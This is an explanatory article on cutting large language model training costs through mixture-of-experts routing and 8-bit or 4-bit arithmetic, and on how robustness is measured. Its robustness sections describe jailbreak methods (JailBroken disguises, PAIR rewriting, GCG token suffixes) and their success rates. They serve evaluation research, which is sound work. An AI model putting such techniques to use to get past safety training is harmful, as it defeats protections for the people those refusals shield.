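# Cheaper training of large language models and its effect on robustness

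## What does it cost to train a large language model, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, so developers have tried hard to cut the cost. They run only part of the network on each word, compute with less precise numbers, or change the learning procedure and the text that the model learns from. Some researchers suspect that a cheaply trained model might be easier to trick into harmful behaviour, or harder to make safe in the first place.

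A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers used to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to make that batch's actual next tokens more probable. This reduces the model's error, called the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the standard measure of loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. If that probability is always one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it is always one tenth, the loss is 2.3.

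A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, including instructions for making a bomb. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on sample conversations and then usually rewards it for answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as intended.

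### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues got the 6 by counting the operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the prediction's error. At each layer, it does two calculations of the same size as the forward one. One finds the correction to that layer's parameters, and the other finds the error to pass to the layer below. Together these take four operations per parameter,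 bringing the total to six.

The token count is the amount of text the model trains on, with repeated text counted each time. The parameter count for a dense model includes every parameter, because every token uses all of them. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a small component called the router sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how that research group fills in its database of models, therefore counts only the experts active for a given token.

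The rule is approximate. It leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the network compares each token with earlier ones, because that part grows with the length of the text and not with the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they mostly used passages of 1,024 tokens, which were short relative to the width of their models. The omission starts to matter with very long documents.

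DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because DeepSeek published the necessary numbers. It is an MoE model with 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting the total parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, about eighteen times too much. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* does the calculation with active parameters and rounds the result to 3 × 10²⁴. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ from its own general formulas and concludes that DeepSeek's architecture "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws".

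For comparison, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Meta model trained on a similar amount of text, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model card for DeepSeek's newer V4 series (DeepSeek, 2026) gives the parameter counts of a large "Pro" and a small "Flash" version, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the token counts. The V4 figures in the last column below come from applying the rule to these counts.

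| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

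V4-Flash took in more than twice as much text as V3 and still needed less compute.

### From operations to dollars

Developers pay for chips by the hour, so an estimate in dollars needs GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one graphics chip working for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

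Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the chip reaches in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion and 2.66 million for all of pretraining. From these figures, Epoch AI calculated a utilization of about 23%. It puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%, so DeepSeek's savings in operations did not reduce chip time as much as they could have.

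In *DeepSeek v3*, Willison cites the company's own total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training, including post-training, which comes to $5,576,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The rent is the less certain figure. Denain and Wu give a range of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The hours are better supported, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicted 2.5 million without using DeepSeek's reported figure, and Epoch AI found no sign that the company had understated its costs.

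Willison also notes that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model. It also took about eleven and a half times as many operations. Meta and DeepSeek therefore did nearly the same amount of arithmetic per GPU-hour, and DeepSeek used fewer GPU-hours almost entirely because its model required less arithmetic.

The widely quoted $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 is the rental value of the chips during the final run, though people often misread it as the price of building the model. It excludes experiments, salaries and overhead, which Epoch AI notes are also missing from its own, similar figure. Experiments alone can cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu found that the final training of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. DeepSeek has published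 no such share, but if its own were in that range, the computing behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. Staff costs are additional. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put researchers and engineers at 29–49% of the full development cost of the models it examined, and energy at only 2–6%.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released in January 2025, added little to the cost of final training runs. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training had cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later disclosed a lower figure of $294,000 for training on 512 chips, which Heise's *Deepseek-R1* reported when the company's paper came out in *Nature*. Both sums are tiny compared with what the largest developers now spend on all their computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July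 to September 2026 alone, a rate that would use up $5.6 million in about an hour and a quarter.

### Where savings can come from

The cost formula leaves a developer with three things to work on, apart from bargaining over the rent.

One way to make training cheaper is to reduce the number of operations per token, which is six times the number of active parameters. The developer can do this by training a smaller model, or a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which has many parameters but uses few of them for each token.

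The cost of training also depends on how long each operation takes. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and these numbers also take up less memory and move between chips more quickly. In the simplest case, going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers halves the storage for whatever the developer converts (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*). Recent Nvidia chips have circuits for 8-bit and, in the newest generation, 4-bit arithmetic. The savings show up in GPU-hours but not in FLOP counts, because Epoch AI and others count an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one.

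The third is the amount of training needed to reach a given loss. Better data, a better optimizer (the rule that turns errors into corrections) or a stronger model to learn from can each reduce the number of tokens or steps required. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05 when the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. On that curve, lowering the loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times the compute, so a method that lowers it that much on its own is as useful as nearly tripling the compute. Their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact exponent shouldn't be relied on today, but the curve is still very flat. Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, took around twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but does clearly worse on benchmarks, which Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek's better methods.

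### What counts as robust

A system is robust if it keeps working as intended while somebody tries to make it fail. Researchers measure several kinds of robustness in language models, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The oldest measure of robustness is accuracy on adversarially altered inputs. Researchers take a task with known right answers, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, and change each input to try to cause a mistake without changing the right answer. Swapping in synonyms or adding typing errors is often enough. The score is the share of altered inputs that the model still gets right, and it does not take harm into account.

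Researchers measure refusal by sending the model a list of harmful requests in plain words and counting how many it declines. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model do what its safety training taught it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer under a given attack. Much of the field uses the requests in *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of 510 harmful behaviours. *HarmBench* found only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, an earlier and very popular list, after merging near-duplicates. A success rate on AdvBench therefore covers much less variety than the length of the list suggests.

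Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which the model declines harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Researchers need the over-refusal rate alongside the other measures, because a model that refused everything would be useless but still have a perfect refusal rate and an attack success rate of zero.

A model can also lose its tendency to refuse. Anyone who has its parameters can train it further, which may weaken the effects of safety training even if the new data are harmless. To measure whether refusals persist, researchers train the model on new data and then repeat the refusal test.

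The refusal rate on plain harmful requests is a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks, though it is the easiest measure to collect. Plain harmful requests look much like the examples in safety training, whereas attackers look for inputs that don't. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a model refuses each attempt 95% of the time, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will succeed at least once for about 40% of requests (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

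Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, show that how robust a model appears depends heavily on the attack. They allowed each attack up to ten queries per request, on 200 HarmBench behaviours, and had another language model judge the answers. One attack, JailBroken, picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request, such as role-play or encoding it as gibberish. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request based on the previous reply. GCG, which needs access to the model's parameters, appends a string of tokens to the request and changes them step by step to make a reply beginning "Sure, here is" more probable. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests, JailBroken on 86% and PAIR on 98%. GCG's low figure is partly due to the query limit, as the method normally runs for hundreds of steps. Even so, testing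 with GCG alone would have made the model seem far more robust than it was against the other two attacks.

The same study found that a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was more resistant to one attack but less resistant to another. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, JailBroken's barely changed, and GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG finds strings of tokens unlike anything in that training.

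Attack success rates also depend on how researchers decide that an attack has worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 studies and found no common definition of a harmful answer. Some researchers use a trained classifier or another language model as judge. A cruder method, which goes back to a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes apologies, but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". Detailed instructions for a crime would therefore count as a refusal if they included the word "never", while a useless, rambling answer would count as a successful attack if it contained none of the phrases. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the requests, the attack, the number of tries and the method of judging are all the same.

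### Comparing like with like

In early 2025 researchers at the networking company Cisco tested DeepSeek-R1 and suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety. Comparing one finished model with others cannot show whether the training methods were the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, DeepSeek-V3 is an MoE model trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, while Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model trained mostly with 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek and Meta also used different data and post-training, and put different amounts of work into safety. If one model is jailbroken more often, any of these differences could be the reason.

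A difference in robustness could have four separate causes. Architecture is the shape of the network, especially whether it is dense or a mixture of experts. Precision is the number of bits used to store the model's numbers or compute with them. The recipe is the course of training, including the data, the optimizer, the number of tokens, and the order of the post-training stages. Safety investment is how much safety training and testing the developer paid for. A developer can reduce the operations per token by changing the architecture or the model's size, the cost of each operation by changing the precision, and the number of tokens or steps by changing the recipe. None of these savings requires spending less on safety, though a company short of money may well do both. Cutting safety training also saves little. Pretraining took 2.66 million of DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours, which leaves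 about 4% for everything that came afterwards, so skipping safety training altogether would hardly have changed the total.

The remedy is a matched comparison, in which two models differ only in the factor under test. Ehghaghi and colleagues made one for the training recipe by attacking four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of its training. All four have the same architecture and pretraining. With the JailBroken attack, the success rate was 100% for the pretrained model and 50% after training on sample conversations. It rose to 67% after a stage that used people's preferences between pairs of answers, and to 90% after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check, as in mathematics. The other two attacks showed the same fall and a smaller rise. The 40-point rise under JailBroken came from post-training alone, in a dense model.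 Researchers therefore have to rule out differences in post-training before they attribute a model's weaker defences to a mixture of experts or 8-bit arithmetic.

Matching is easiest for precision, because a researcher can take one finished model, round its numbers to 4 bits and test it before and after. This comparison covers only rounding after training, and a model trained in low precision from the start might behave differently. Matching is much harder for architecture, because somebody has to train both models and it is not obvious what to hold equal. A dense model matched to DeepSeek-V3 could have 37 billion parameters, to match the active ones, 671 billion, to match the total, or however many it needs to reach the same loss. The choice matters because an MoE model might look less robust than a dense model with the same total parameters but more robust than one that cost the same to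 train.

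## How does a mixture-of-experts model save training compute?

An MoE model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token. The developer can therefore add many more parameters, which give the model much more capacity to store what it learns, while barely changing the compute per token.

A large language model is a stack of layers, each of which applies attention and then a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. An MoE model keeps the attention but replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called experts. Each layer has its own experts, and training alone determines what each one does, since nobody assigns them subjects.

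*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral with eight experts per layer, two of which run for each token. It has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any given token. If S is the number of parameters, in billions, that every token uses, and E is the number in one expert per layer, added up over all the layers, then S + 8E = 47 and S + 2E = 13, so E is about 5.7 and S about 1.7. Nearly all of the parameters are therefore in the experts, and each token skips six of the eight experts in every layer. Training takes about 78 billion operations per token, against 282 billion for a dense model with 47 billion parameters.

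### One token's path through a layer

When a token reaches an MoE layer, it is a list of numbers, x, which is 7,168 numbers long in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The router holds a list of the same length for each expert, rᵢ. It multiplies x and rᵢ entry by entry and adds up the products to get x · rᵢ, which is large when the two lists point in a similar direction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) then converts this number to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

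sᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x · rᵢ))

The router selects the k experts with the highest scores. It divides each selected score by the sum of the selected scores, which gives weights wᵢ that add up to one. The layer's output is

y = x + F_shared(x) + Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x)

where Fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the k selected experts only. F_shared is a shared expert, which runs for every token without going through the router. The x at the front carries the input forward unchanged, so the experts only supply a correction to it.

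Suppose that a layer has four experts and k = 2, and that the token is just two numbers long, x = (1, 2).

| Expert | Router's list r | x · r | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 0.818 | 0.528 | (1.0, −0.5) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1.00 | 0.269 | none | not computed |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.472 | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.24) | 0.98 | 0.727 | none | not computed |

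Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. The weighted sum of their outputs is 0.528 × (1.0, −0.5) + 0.472 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.62, 0.11). If the shared expert's output is (0.1, 0.3), the layer passes on (1, 2) + (0.1, 0.3) + (0.62, 0.11) = (1.72, 2.41).

Experts 2 and 4 do no computation for this token in the forward pass or the backward pass. Their parameters did not affect the prediction, so they need no gradients for this token. The layer therefore saves all six operations for each of those parameters. The router adds very little computation. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it has about 2.8 million parameters per layer, compared with 66 million in a single expert.

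Models differ in how they score and weight experts. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open MoE models and found that five of them skip the division, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than one. Most of the nine replace the sigmoid with the softmax function, which makes the scores of all the experts, selected or not, add up to one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses no learned scores in its first three MoE layers. Instead, a fixed formula called a hash function assigns experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary.

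### Why routers collapse, and how developers prevent it

Without intervention, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. The experts start out random, and some happen to score slightly higher than others. Those experts receive the tokens, so they are the ones trained. As they improve, using them lowers the loss, so training raises their scores further. An expert that receives no tokens isn't trained and can't catch up. In the extreme case, the same k experts handle every token, and the model is in effect a small dense model that takes up the memory of a large one.

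Even a mild imbalance in the experts' workloads wastes time. Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, and the layer isn't finished until the busiest chip is. With four experts on four chips, the layer takes 1.6 times as long if one expert gets 40% of the work instead of 25%.

The standard remedy, which Google used in its early MoE system GShard, is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance added to the prediction loss. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is

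balance loss = α × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens sent to expert i, divided by the number it would get under an even split. Pᵢ is the expert's average share of the router's scores. With four experts and perfect balance, every f is 1 and every P is 0.25, so the sum of fᵢPᵢ is 1. If all tokens are split evenly between experts 1 and 2, the f values are 2, 2, 0 and 0. With P values of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum rises to 1.6. Training can reduce the sum by lowering the scores of the overloaded experts.

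The constant α sets how much balance matters relative to prediction, and it is hard to choose. If α is too small, the router still collapses. If it is too large, the router sends tokens to poorly suited experts to balance the load, and the model predicts worse.

A capacity limit is a cruder method that caps how many tokens each expert processes per batch. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and k = 2, an even split is 500 tokens per expert, and a developer who allows 25% of slack would set the limit at 625. If a token is routed to a full expert, that expert adds nothing to the token's output. If all the experts chosen for the token are full, the output is only x plus whatever the shared expert adds. The limit guarantees that no chip gets too much work, but the model may process the same token differently depending on which other tokens are in the batch.

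DeepSeek's approach keeps the balancing mostly out of the loss. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, and the router selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same small fixed amount, which is 0.001 in DeepSeek-V4. The weights still come from the original scores, so the bias affects only which experts run. In the example above, if expert 3 were overloaded and expert 4 underloaded for three steps, their adjusted scores would be 0.728 and 0.730, and the router would send the token to expert 4.

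DeepSeek found that this performed better than balancing by auxiliary loss alone. Both V3 and V4 still keep a very weak auxiliary loss, with α = 0.0001 in V4, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, replaces the gradual adjustment with a direct calculation. Its method, Quantile Balancing, sets the allocation from the distribution of router scores (Kimi, 2026). If an expert should get 2% of the tokens, the cutoff is the score that only 2% of the tokens exceed, and the developer has no step size to tune. An earlier, approximate form of this method averaged the cutoffs found on separate chips. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) improved on it by computing the cutoff over the whole batch, but tested only one model size with one random seed, so the gain may not hold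 elsewhere.

### Smaller experts and shared experts

Early MoE models had a few large experts per layer. DeepSeek's designs split them into many small ones and select proportionally more for each token. A layer that selects 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. If the developer splits each expert into four and selects 8 of the resulting 64, the layer has the same number of active parameters but about 4.4 billion possible combinations. The router can then match the combination much more closely to the token.

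*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the shared expert as a way to avoid duplication. All tokens need some of the same processing, such as basic grammar. If every expert had to learn it separately, the model would store many copies of the same knowledge. A shared expert can hold one copy and leave the routed experts free to differ. The chips can also compute the shared expert while they wait for tokens to travel between them.

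A model with fine-grained experts doesn't need a shared expert, however. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B selects 8 of 128 small experts and has no shared expert. Its training balances the load among experts only over very large batches, so some routed experts can take on the work a shared expert would otherwise do. Three of the nine models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues examined also have no shared expert.

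*LatentMoE* (2026) reduces the computation each expert needs in another way. The layer first compresses the token's list of numbers, then sends the shorter list to the experts. Halving the list's length halves the size of each expert and the amount of data sent to it, so the developer can have twice as many experts and select twice as many with the same total computation and data transfer. Kimi K3 uses a version of this design and, according to Kimi's model card, shortens each token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts process it.

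### How sparse the models have become

Sparsity is the number of routed experts divided by the number selected for each token. The table shows how it has changed since Mixtral.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts selected | Sparsity | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 | 4 | 0 |
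| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 32 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 48 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 64 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 56 | 2 |

The K2 figures come from its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). K3's active parameter count comes from *Kimi K3* (2026) and matches the model card. From DeepSeek-V3 to K3, total parameters grew by a factor of 4.2 and active parameters by a factor of 2.8. Sparsity did not rise at every step, since K3 is slightly less sparse than V4-Pro. Processing a token takes about three times as much compute in K3 as in K2. The largest open models have kept growing in both operations per token and stored parameters.

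A mixture-of-experts model always activates a larger share of its parameters than of its routed experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects 1.6% of its routed experts but uses 3.1% of its parameters, because attention and the shared expert run for every token. Each expert has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66 million parameters. The six routed experts and one shared expert that run in each of the 61 layers have 28 billion in total, so about 21 billion of the 49 billion active parameters are outside the experts. Selecting three routed experts instead of six would save only about 12 billion, or a quarter of the compute. Beyond a certain point, a developer can't save much more by running fewer experts and has to reduce the compute that attention uses.

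### How much compute sparsity saves

A fair measure of the saving is how many times as much compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a scaling law for this ratio, based on the training budget, the share of experts that run and how finely the developer divides the experts. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, it predicted that a model running 3.1% of its experts, the same proportion as DeepSeek-V3, would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense one.

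The study then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model had 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and the dense one had 6.1 billion. The MoE model reached a lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the MoE model took 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and the dense model took 3.7 × 10²², or 7.2 times as much.

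The comparison is well controlled because both models were trained on the same data, but both were small. Training V3 took over 300 times the study's 10²² FLOP, and the scaling law depends on the compute budget, so the factor of seven can't be assumed to hold for V3. The MoE model also needed almost three times as many total parameters to match the dense model, which shows that a parameter in an MoE model contributes less to performance than one in a dense model.

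*Kimi K2* estimated how much training compute higher sparsity saves by keeping the number of selected experts at 8 and varying the total. To reach a loss of 1.5, a sparsity of 48 needed an estimated 1.69 times less compute than a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than 16, and 1.15 times less than 32. Each doubling from 8 to 32 therefore saved about 17 or 18% of the compute but nearly doubled the memory for the experts. The developers stopped at 48 because higher sparsity made the training system more complicated.

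*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, adding experts often changed the constants in a scaling law but not the exponent. Where that holds, an MoE model has a lower loss than a dense model at the same compute, but its loss falls no faster as compute grows. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues found for dense models, a sevenfold gain in efficiency lowers loss by about 9% at the same compute.

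Moonshot AI reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. That figure also reflects a new attention design and better data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the extra experts alone.

### What it costs in memory, communication and stability

These savings are in operations. An MoE model still has to keep every expert in memory, because any token might need any of them. Mixtral does about as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but takes up as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. Moonshot AI stores K3's weights at 4 bits per parameter, which takes about 1.4 terabytes, and recommends running the model on 64 or more chips with fast connections between them. Training takes several times more memory than storing the weights, because it also requires storing gradients and the optimizer's state.

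The size of the batch determines how much this matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, so if the tokens were spread evenly, each expert received about 1.5 million per batch, enough to keep a chip busy. A finished model, however, writes one token at a time for each user. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that even with 256 requests running together, each expert in the models they timed handled at most 32 tokens per step on average. The chip then spends its time reading the experts' parameters from memory rather than doing arithmetic. MoE models therefore have a greater advantage in training than in serving a small number of users.

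Placing the experts on different chips also adds communication, because in every layer each token has to be sent to its selected experts and the results sent back. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each expert a token visits requires 132 million operations and about 21.5 kilobytes of traffic. With six experts in each of 61 layers, the traffic comes to nearly 8 megabytes per token for one forward pass if all the experts are on other chips.

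DeepSeek-V2 reduced traffic between devices by restricting each token to experts on a few of them. V4 drops this kind of restriction and overlaps the traffic with computation instead. Its software divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips can compute one group while the tokens for the next are still arriving. On inference workloads, this was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap. DeepSeek also found that communication took less time than computation in each MoE layer, so good software can overlap nearly all of it. A developer without such software would lose part of the saving.

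Training can also become unstable. While training V4, DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in the loss. Going back to an earlier save and restarting helped only for a while. The jumps always came with extreme values in the MoE layers, and routing seemed to make these values worse. DeepSeek solved the problem with two changes:

- It capped some of the values inside each expert, mostly at 10.
- When a jump occurred, it switched for a time to choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the network's parameters, so that an update to the network could not immediately change the routing too. This made training about 20% slower while it was on, but it was on so rarely that the total cost was negligible.

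*DeepSeek-V4* states that its developers don't fully understand why either change works. Highly sparse models can train stably, though. DeepSeek-V3 trained without a rollback, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens at a sparsity of 48 without a jump in the loss. V4-Pro was larger and sparser than both, and it also changed the attention design and the connections between layers, so its instability can't be attributed to sparsity alone.

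MoE models may also need more varied data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense and MoE models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and found that the MoE models overfit more when training text was repeated, meaning that they learned that text at the expense of their performance on new text. This could reduce the advantage of MoE models for developers who run short of good text.

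### Why a tiny change can switch experts

A dense network is continuous, so a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the output. In an MoE layer, even a tiny change in the input can switch which experts are selected and make the output jump.

In the worked example, expert 3 beat expert 4 by 0.731 to 0.727. If the token changes from (1, 2) to (1.02, 2), expert 3's score falls to 0.727 and expert 4's rises to 0.729, so expert 4 runs instead. If expert 4's output is (−0.9, 0.1) and the other outputs stay the same, the layer's output changes from (1.72, 2.41) to (1.23, 2.08). A change of 0.02 in one input number has therefore changed the two output numbers by 0.49 and 0.33.

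The size of such a jump is the weight at which the two experts swap, multiplied by the difference between their outputs. It can be small if the two experts have learned to do similar things. Selecting more experts also makes each jump smaller, because each expert then has a lower weight. But a model with hundreds of experts has many more near-ties. A token in DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes through 58 layers with learned routers. A switch in an early layer changes the input to every later one, which may cause more switches.

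Rounding alone can switch a token to a different expert. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, which is the gap between experts 3 and 4 in the example. The order of addition also matters, because a computer rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. That order can depend on which other requests the chip is processing. DeepSeek wrote its own routines for V4 to ensure that a token gives exactly the same result wherever it is in a batch. In reinforcement learning, the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them may round differently and so select different experts for the same token.

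Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how much such numerical noise affects whole answers. They gave seven MoE models the same harmful requests several times in different orders, and the attack success rate changed by at most 2.75 percentage points between runs. This net change is small, but answers that became harmful partly cancel out answers that became safe. It also includes the effects of rounding throughout the network, not only in the routers.

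The hash-based layers at the start of DeepSeek-V4 avoid the problem because they choose experts by a token's number in the vocabulary, which rounding can't change. But misspelling a word or replacing it with a synonym changes the tokens themselves, and the new tokens may go to entirely different experts.

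## How can a model be trained with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers?

A mixture-of-experts model does fewer operations per token, while low-precision training does the same number of operations faster but introduces rounding error. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes, and a large model usually fails to train if the developer simply rounds everything to 4 bits. Successful methods round only the inputs to the largest multiplications and keep precise copies of values that accumulate over many steps.

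### What the bits mean

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent sets a power of two, which fixes the number's rough size, and the mantissa gives its position between that power of two and the next. More exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format can hold, and more mantissa bits put its values closer together. A format named E4M3 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a sign bit.

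BF16, the standard 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. From 1 up to (but not including) 2, it has 128 evenly spaced values. FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 has 8 values in that interval and reaches 448, while E5M2 has only 4 but reaches 57,344. The 4-bit format, E2M1, has just 1 and 1.5 there, and its full list of magnitudes is

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

For an exponent e of 1, 2 or 3 and a mantissa bit m, the magnitude is 2^(e−1) × (1 + m/2), so e = 3 and m = 1 give 4 × 1.5 = 6. The codes with e = 0 stand for 0 and 0.5.

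The numbers in a neural network can be far larger or smaller than these, so a block of neighbouring numbers shares a scale, a factor that brings them all into range. The two main 4-bit formats are MXFP4, an open industry standard, and Nvidia's NVFP4. They use the same eight magnitudes and differ only in their scales. The speeds below are peak multiplication rates on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, from Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

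| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Numbers per scale | Kind of scale | Bits per number, with scale | Peak speed against BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | no scale | none | 16 | 1× |
| MXFP8 (a form of FP8) | 4 and 3, or 5 and 2 | 32 | power of two | 8.25 | 2× |
| MXFP4 | 2 and 1 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 | 4× to 6× |
| NVFP4 | 2 and 1 | 16 | E4M3 number | 4.5 | 4× to 6× |

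*QATFactory* (2026) lists the two 4-bit formats at 4.25 and 4.50 bits per number. The extra quarter or half bit comes from an 8-bit scale, which is shared by 32 numbers in the first format and 16 in the second.

### Rounding a block, and what one outlier does to it

To round a block, the software divides the block's largest magnitude by 6 to get the scale. It then divides every number in the block by the scale and rounds each result to the nearest of the eight magnitudes, keeping the sign. Multiplying a rounded result by the scale gives an approximation of the original number.

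If the largest number in a block of six is 0.60, the scale is 0.60 ÷ 6 = 0.1, because 6 is the largest value the 4-bit format can represent. Another number in the block, −0.43, is divided by the scale to give −4.3, rounded to −4, and multiplied back to −0.40. If a seventh number, 6.00, is added to the block, the scale rises to 1 and −0.43 rounds to −0.5, so its rounding error grows from 0.03 to 0.07.

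| Original | Recovered without the outlier | Recovered with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| −0.43 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |
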